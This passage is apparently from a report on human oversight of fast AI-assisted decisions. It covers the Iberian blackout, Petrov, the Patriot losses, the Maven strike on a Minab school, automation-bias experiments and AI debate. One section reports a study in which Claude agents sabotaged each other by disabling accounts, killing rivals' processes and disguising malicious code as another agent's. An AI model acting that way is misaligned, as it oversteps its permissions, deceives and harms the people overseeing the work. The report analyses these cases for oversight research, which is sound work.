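The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was not an AI failure, but it is relevant here because a grid can collapse within seconds and its operators, unlike enemies, all want to prevent that. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two unaffected operators. The panel found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of power plants.

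Grid equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage when the voltage gets dangerously high. But a power plant that disconnects may have been helping to hold the voltage down, and the power lines it fed now carry less current, which also tends to raise the voltage. The higher voltage can push the next plant over its limit.

The operators had some warning. Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid shortly after noon and again at about 12:19. Spanish and French operators reduced the flow of electricity from Spain to France, and the Spanish operator connected more lines. These steps calmed the swings but also raised the voltage.

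The first power plants disconnected at 12:32. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and by 12:33:24 their system had collapsed. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, which was all the electricity the two countries were using.

In the 2025 Iberian blackout, operators could see the voltage rising on their screens, but they had to manually switch some of the equipment that lowers it. The Citizen's report on the inquiry, *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), lists delayed responses among the causes. Even a fast operator would have had little time to find the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out while more plants were disconnecting.

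The automatic defences acted in time, but one of them was suited to a shortage of electricity rather than to high voltage. As the grid lost power plants, this defence cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

The lines to France disconnected automatically at 12:33:21, which helped keep the collapse from spreading across Europe. People then did most of the recovery work, restarting plants and bringing in electricity from France and Morocco. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. The operators were therefore most useful in the half hour before the cascade and the hours after it. An intermediary in a fast conflict might also be most useful before and after the fastest events, although a destroyed city could not be restored within hours.

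### Petrov's false alarm in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to respond, and he phoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm.

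The Soviet government never published an inquiry, so most of the story comes from later recollections by Petrov and his commander. Petrov's screens showed a launch warning that the computer rated highly reliable, but colleagues who checked the satellite's images saw no missile. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov, an engineer, knew that the system was new and had faults. He also thought it made no sense for the Americans to start a nuclear war with only five of their more than a thousand missiles. The alarm ended when the radars found nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

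His doubt was reasonable on the odds alone. Suppose the system gives a false alarm one night a year, and the chance of an American attack on any given night is one in 100,000. Only about one alarm in 275 would then be real. But if a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack that night to one in 100, an alarm would have an almost four in five chance of being real. False alarms are therefore hardest for a supervisor to dismiss in a severe crisis, when they could do the most damage. The autumn of 1983 was already tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before the actual alarm, killing all 269 people aboard.

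Petrov controlled only what his superiors heard first, and could not launch missiles or forbid a launch. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, has argued that his superiors would probably not have retaliated on satellite data alone. If so, Petrov prevented a dangerous alarm in Moscow, but other people and the radars could still have prevented a war if he had reported an attack.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

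Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire either on a crew's order or by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. A British military board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal requesting identification, but the Tornado's identification equipment was not working and did not reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired because they believed a missile was heading for them.

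The crew formally served as the human in the loop, but they had little basis for judging the computer's classification. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see the wider airspace picture available to other units. Their training had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

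A day or two later, instruments in an American F-16 warned its pilot that a radar was preparing to guide a missile at the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows that each side's equipment can make the other look hostile even when both belong to the same military and neither wants a fight.

Patriot operators then changed their procedure and kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire without a further step. On 2 April a battery near Karbala detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so the order let it shoot. Its missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

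In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's heavy reliance on automatic operation and recommended giving its operators more control. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Had the system mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. As with Petrov's satellites, when real attacks are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

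Petrov also had more reason to wait than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. He could wait for radar to show whether missiles were coming, and no weapon would fire if he did nothing. The Patriot crew thought that waiting might kill them. Automation bias may have contributed to their decision to fire, but even a sceptical crew would have found it hard to risk their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong.

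### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US military's campaign against Iran in 2026 involved far more decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how officers used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system could then rank targets and suggest which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. An officer could find a target and order an attack in the same program.

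The roughly 1,000 targets of the first day average one every 86 seconds. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

Even at an average of one target every 86 seconds, people may have spent longer approving each one, because many can work at the same time and planners can prepare a target list long before a war. Identifying targets took 2,000 analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and now apparently takes about 20, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift without breaks and split 1,000 targets between them, they would have a little over 14 minutes for each, which is enough to read a file but hardly enough to question everything in it.

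Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No published evidence contradicts this, but a strike on the first morning of the war showed that a human decision can do little to protect people when the information behind it is wrong.

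#### The school in Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. According to Amnesty International (2026), the US and Israel began their strikes across the country at 9:45 that morning, and one resident said that at around 10:00 staff started calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45. Witnesses and local media put the strike between about 11:16 and 11:20, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

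The death toll also differs between sources. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The county prosecutor counted 156 dead, including a fetus, after first reporting 168. A July letter to the Pentagon released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites at least 175 deaths, about 120 of them children. KEYT, a US television station, carried an Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The two lowest totals are based on the most detailed identification of individual victims.

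The building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that someone had fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later changes included three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

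The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, says that in 2019 an analyst noted the changes to the building in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

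Commanders could have ordered a separate check of the intelligence, called target vetting, but this step is optional and it is unclear whether anyone took it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If the sources are right, the military skipped a safeguard against this error to save time.

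#### How far AI was to blame

The evidence does not show that AI chose the school. Klare quotes officials who told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The wrong label was already in the data that Central Command received, so an officer working from paper maps could have made the same mistake.

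Later reporting suggests Maven played a larger part, though still not the main one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts, despite the article's headline. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Some personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data, and later added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

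That expectation may be the most worrying detail for human supervision. The officers could assume that the software had checked the data, while the software's maker assumed that the military had. A person's approval then adds little, because nobody has checked the data.

#### After the first missile

By the teacher's account, the second missile came less than a minute after the first, and no supervisor is known to have tried to stop it. The larger campaign could have been paused afterwards. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. But Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. The bombing continued until the truce that Pakistan helped arrange in April.

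A mediator trying to calm either side that week would also have struggled to establish what had happened. President Trump's administration at first blamed Iran without offering evidence, according to Chatham House, and the Pentagon has still not published its findings.

### Failures of speed and failures of information

In some of these cases people mainly lacked time, while in others they had the wrong facts and would probably have made the same decision even with another hour. The two groups need different remedies. The table gives a judgment on each case, based on the evidence above.

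| Case | Would more time alone have helped? | Would better information have helped in the time available? |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Yes, since buyers returned after five seconds | Doubtful, since traders who saw the fall sooner might have withdrawn sooner |
| Iberian blackout | Yes, operators could have lowered the voltage | Yes in the half hour before, but hardly in the last 90 seconds |
| Petrov's alarm | Yes, the radars would settle the question | Yes, a second satellite with a different view might have exposed the error |
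| Tornado | Probably, because its flight path would have changed | Yes, a working identification signal could have cleared it |
| Minab school | Only if someone used the time to check recent images | Yes, recent images showed a school |

An automatic pause would help with the first kind of failure if everyone had to observe it. It would not have saved the school if the officers had only reread the same file during the pause. Semafor reports that people who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The false report about the Chinese ship was also mainly a failure of information.

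An intermediary with its own sources could help with the second kind. Public information showed that a school stood on the site, so an outsider would not have needed access to secrets. The United Nations tried something similar in Syria by giving the warring parties the coordinates of hospitals and other protected sites. Some of those sites came under attack anyway, and a UN inquiry in 2020 found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible for several of the attacks. Such a list can correct an honest mistake, but it does not protect the sites from an attacker who wants to hit them.

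Speed can also leave commanders without the information they need. Checking a satellite image takes time, so a commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day has a reason to skip the check. Lawfare published an argument that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI. That may be right about Minab, but faster software lets a flawed process produce many more strikes before anyone notices the flaw.

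These cases don't show how often automated systems fail, because people remember them for their drama. Patriot's three victims are on record, but nobody has a comparable count of the times when its speed saved a crew or when a hesitant operator let a real missile through. Petrov became famous because he was right to doubt a warning. Human judgment could also lead an officer to dismiss a real one, but a list of successful doubters leaves out such errors.

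A better test would compare many strikes with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) comes closer. It analyzes American strikes in Somalia when the military was first introducing Maven, and finds that civilian harm increased and no evidence that the software reduced it. But the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of the looser rules.

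## Experiments on people who decide with an AI adviser

Experimenters can randomly give similar people different advice and compare their decisions. This comes closer to a comparison with and without an AI adviser than the Somalia strikes allow, since nobody can rerun those strikes without Maven. Experimenters mainly want to know whether a person who must approve a machine's advice adds any judgment of their own, because a person who accepts all of the advice only slows the system down.

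### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can make people act on a machine's bad advice, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own wrong judgment.

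If all the advice is good, an officer who checks it before accepting it looks the same as one who accepts everything, so researchers have to include some bad advice. They ask for the person's own answer, show advice that is randomly right or wrong, and then let the person change the answer. When the advice contradicts the first answer, four results are possible.

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
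|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds a supposed teammate then made a recommendation. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

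People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But the advice was sometimes right, so these figures are a better measure of how much people relied on AI than of how often they were wrong to do so.

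Many participants also did barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by copying the AI. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### Cadets and civilians

Officers might behave differently from the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 finished the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

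| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The predicted chances cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

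The rates of algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice. But judging by the number of rounds, the study seems to have counted anyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who had agreed with the AI from the start. If so, a cadet who correctly called a plane friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms.

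It is also uncertain whether West Point's training made the difference. All cadets learn about military technology and the responsible use of AI, but nobody assigned them to it at random. They were better at the task to begin with, and they took the survey three years later, when far more people had used a chatbot. Once the researchers controlled for group membership and the other factors, knowledge of AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the case that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Other parts of their training may have helped, or they may have taken a military task more seriously. The academy could test this by teaching the relevant lessons to half of a class before the experiment and to the other half afterwards.

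Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this label made almost no difference to civilians. (The paper's figures for how often each group switched overall are inconsistent, so the exact rates are doubtful.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It was a reasonable response to the label, but the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Before the Minab strike, some personnel had reportedly put similar faith in Maven.

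A deployed system could also be harder to doubt than the one in the experiment, because an officer whose software is almost always right gets little practice at noticing its errors. The experiment's AI adviser was wrong about half the time, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate.

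In a conflict between two states, a mistake by either side's supervisor can start a war. Suppose both sides' systems wrongly report an attack and recommend striking back. If each supervisor independently has the cadets' 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice, the chance that at least one does so is about 16 per cent. With the civilians' rate it is 33 per cent. The real probabilities can't be estimated from an aircraft quiz, but even with good supervisors, the risk is higher when either of two people can make the mistake than when only one can. Neither study had a second side whose actions might make the mistaken advice look right.

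### Does time pressure make people more compliant?

The aircraft experiments can't settle this, because the harder rounds gave people less time and also hid one of the aircraft's features completely. People switched about 3 percentage points more often in those rounds, but that may be because the hidden feature kept them from seeing the answer.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had participants search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each image. The shorter limit made performance worse for people without software and for people who received the software's advice before looking, but not for those who looked first and received the advice afterwards. Even so, people and software together mostly did worse than the software would have done alone.

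This suggests that an officer should form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. That takes little time when the task is to look at an X-ray for four seconds. But in the missile timeline, an officer who first had to read the raw radar data might use up most of the seven minutes the president has to decide.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect.

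The results depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. They overruled the AI too often when it was right. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also cites these figures. In another experiment, on identifying birds, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the AI's help 90 per cent. Those who knew birds well could apparently tell when to ignore the AI.

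Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple by current standards. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. So the loss persists with newer systems, although only a small share of the results included a test of the AI alone, and effects varied widely between experiments.

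People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since experiments that divided the task may also have differed from the others in other ways. In a crisis, software might merge the radar tracks while an officer considers whether an attack makes political sense. Petrov made a similar judgment when he asked why the Americans would start a war with five missiles.

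*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more optimistic, partly because it defines synergy as an improvement over a person alone. People improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and they improved even on problems the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, people only received advice from the AI, and they did not improve where the AI was wrong. An officer who can only press "approve" or "reject" is more like the people in the second dataset. Letting the officer question the system might help, although the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

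Average accuracy can still be the wrong measure for a supervisor of weapons. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 strikes, 50 of them mistaken, and a supervisor blocks 20 of the mistaken strikes and 38 of the good ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95 to 93.2 per cent, so the supervisor would count as a loss in a meta-analysis. But the number of mistaken strikes carried out falls from 50 to 30. If one mistaken strike could start a nuclear war and a blocked good strike could be carried out the next day, the supervisor is well worth having. That may not hold if the 38 blocked strikes include defences against a real attack.

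### The Air Force trials

In 2025, the US Air Force held three trials of AI tools with its battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The trials were called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The tasks were more realistic than an aircraft quiz, but the published results come from officials who want to promote the tools.

In the second trial, software produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while officers took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans weren't viable, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and mistakes like these take more expertise to catch. However, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With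 AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

The number of options made them hard to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need about 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. In practice the software would have to rank them, and the officer would see only the top-ranked ones.

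*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), an Air Force account, reports that in the third trial, in September 2025, the best tool took less than a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. These figures compare software with people, so they don't show how many bad plans an officer using the software would have caught, or how many good ones the officer would have spoiled.

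The test was also hard on the officers. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately put them under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, some involving space or electronic warfare. One participant had only two years of training. By contrast, the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing documents so that its software could read them, according to *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

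### When an AI adviser could give people more time

Those results support the objection to human approval that people may make more mistakes in a crisis than the machine does. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest. In Santoro's example, soldiers know only that a threat involves a white van, and a white van appears. If their experience gives them systematic clues about which vans are dangerous, engineers can put those clues into a model; otherwise, the soldiers are relying on intuition while tired. Santoro would have people decide beforehand how many missed threats and how much civilian harm to accept, and then watch the system for signs of a wider failure.

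The argument is strongest when the person has only the information the machine has. A supervisor can contribute more with a source the machine lacks, such as a phone line to the other side or a recent photograph of the school in Minab. Santoro's plan also requires enough past cases to test the model. Armies have many past cases involving white vans, but nobody has data on how nuclear powers behave after their AI systems have misinterpreted each other's actions.

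As in the missile timeline, faster software could also leave people more time to decide. Officers who got a set of plans in one minute instead of 19 could spend the other 18 checking the facts or calling the other side. But the Air Force seems to want to use the saved time to take on more tasks, which would leave commanders no more time for each decision than before. Ohlund said the tools in the second trial would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", meaning carry out several attacks at once. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain said after a follow-up trial in May 2026 that the team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken.

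Better warning software could give people more time by preventing false alarms, but it would also change how they respond to the remaining alarms. In the earlier Petrov calculation, about one alarm in 275 was real. If AI cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, about one in 28 would be real. There would be far fewer chances for a disaster, but each alarm would be harder to dismiss, and the officer on duty might never have seen a false one. Exercises with realistic false alarms could give officers some of that experience.

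A government could give people more time to judge by setting aside the time that software saves and forbidding anyone to authorise an irreversible attack until a set time after the first warning, unless it would lose its forces by waiting. A government whose missiles were vulnerable to a first strike might refuse such a rule.

### Why a leader might want less human control

Some leaders may not want a capable supervisor at all, because handing a nuclear threat to a machine is one way to show a rival that they can't back down. The rival can hope that a human leader will shrink from a catastrophic launch, but a computer won't hold back unless someone programs it to. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker.

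*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. British participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when it detects NATO's attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

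In a first survey of 800 members of the public, participants put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying him when the threat was automated, against 11 per cent when he kept control. Participants in a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, again found the automated threat more believable, but the effect of automation on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

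Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament. The politicians thought a launch about equally likely in both versions, at 39 per cent, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they backed down from a machine. The evidence for an advantage is modest because the sample was small and the results were mixed. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to abandon an ally in a real war.

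Even a modest advantage could tempt a leader to automate nuclear threats, despite the danger. Suppose a rival would defy a threat under human control half the time, and the leader would carry it out in one of every ten such cases. The chance of a nuclear launch is then 5 per cent. If automation reduces defiance to 41 per cent, the leader gets their way more often, but every act of defiance triggers a launch, so the chance of a launch rises to 41 per cent. These figures exclude accidents, which the public, though not the politicians, considered more likely with an automated system.

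A leader who understood these odds might prefer to claim that the system had no override and secretly keep one. A rival that suspected this would have less reason to give in, so the leader might invite a trusted inspector to prove that the override was gone. Verification helped prevent war in the bargaining examples, but here passing an honest inspection would make the threat more effective and require removing the last person who could cancel it. A mediator could still persuade both leaders to stop, but someone would then have to find a way to switch off the Russian system before the next NATO aircraft took off.

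## Experiments on people who judge or mediate between AI systems

No published experiment appears to have put a human mediator between two hostile AI systems in a crisis. The closest studies each examine part of the mediator's role. In some, people judge between AI systems that disagree, or mediate a dispute in which one party is an AI. In others, AI agents deal with each other under rules that people could set in advance.

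### A fight in which the agents asked for a human

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a real fight between AI agents, though only over software. Three copies of the same Claude model had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. They soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabling each other's accounts, running scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguising malicious code as another agent's.

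Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that they had conflicting orders and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic did not test what a human could have done next. Resolving this conflict would have been easy, since a manager with authority over all three agents could have picked a language. Rival governments have no such manager. The order of events is also worrying, because Anthropic's most capable models often locked out their rivals first and made peace afterwards. That order would be more dangerous in a war, because a missile strike can't be reversed the way an account lockout can.

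### How AI debate works

A person called on to mediate between AI agents may first have to decide which agent is right. AI debate is a procedure for deciding this. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

Suppose the judge has to decide whether the crate on the Chinese ship holds weapons components or industrial pumps, and it really holds pumps. The AI arguing for weapons has to explain away the shipping papers, the weight of the crate and the buyer's line of business. Its opponent can attack each explanation and needs to find only one that fails. The judge has to recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out, but doesn't have to discover it. Debate therefore favours the truth only if judges can tell real flaws from invented ones.

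In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

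Each judge read two rival statements, chose one and rated their confidence in the choice. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each. They wrote their opening arguments at the same time, then read and replied to each other's. The debate lasted three rounds, with a limit of 100 words a turn. The judge read the exchange and chose again. Other judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

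| What the human judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but the judges' final accuracy of 57.6 per cent was only modestly better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. This group started about 10 percentage points below the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve.

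The vote was more accurate than one judge alone, but discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before people talked the question over and 62 per cent after. A government that wanted several opinions could therefore ask its advisers separately and save the time of a meeting. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75 per cent. But fewer than three judgments in ten were that confident, so a president who waited for a confident judge would often have no verdict.

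### Whether an AI would judge better

People improved more than the weaker AI models did but were less accurate. The paper's title could give the impression that they judged better. Without debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time, and a debate raised this to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85 per cent and fell to 79, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned many of the answers in training. No model's training data would include the cargo of a ship that sailed last week, so the AI judges might lose much of their lead over people in a crisis.

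AI judges did worse in a study by Carro and colleagues when they shared blind spots. The study gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them deliberate in panels of seven. Judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1 and 27.8 per cent respectively. Washington and Beijing would therefore gain little from a panel of AI judges all based on the same model.

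An earlier experiment, whose judges started with more knowledge, produced a smaller improvement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources and take questions from the judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, and both groups improved by about 7 points.

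With a single adviser, the judges' accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60 per cent. The damage was greatest when the judge had started out right and the adviser argued for a false answer. Only 49 per cent of those judgments were still right at the end. A leader who hears only from their own side's system is in much the same position, and even a weak opposing case might be a useful protection.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. GPT-4o judges with no special instructions did about as well as people, at 69.8 per cent. AI judges reached 78.5 per cent when given personas describing a person's background and beliefs about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues got results close to those of people with a similar method, so the advantage of personas may depend on the topic or on how consistently the model follows its assigned beliefs.

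Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a weaker AI judge benefits from debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them.

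Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and no people took part. But officers could make the same mistake of noting that the second system disagrees and then moving on. A single critique may be enough, since it gave most of the benefit in the experiment and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

### Why a crisis is harder to judge

An American president would have seven minutes in the missile timeline. That might be enough time for a judge to hear both sides, though probably not to check what they said with anyone else. Each task in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, but the debates that Carro and colleagues used were at most 600 words long, which most people can read in under three minutes. A single critique would take less time to read, and AI systems could write either within seconds.

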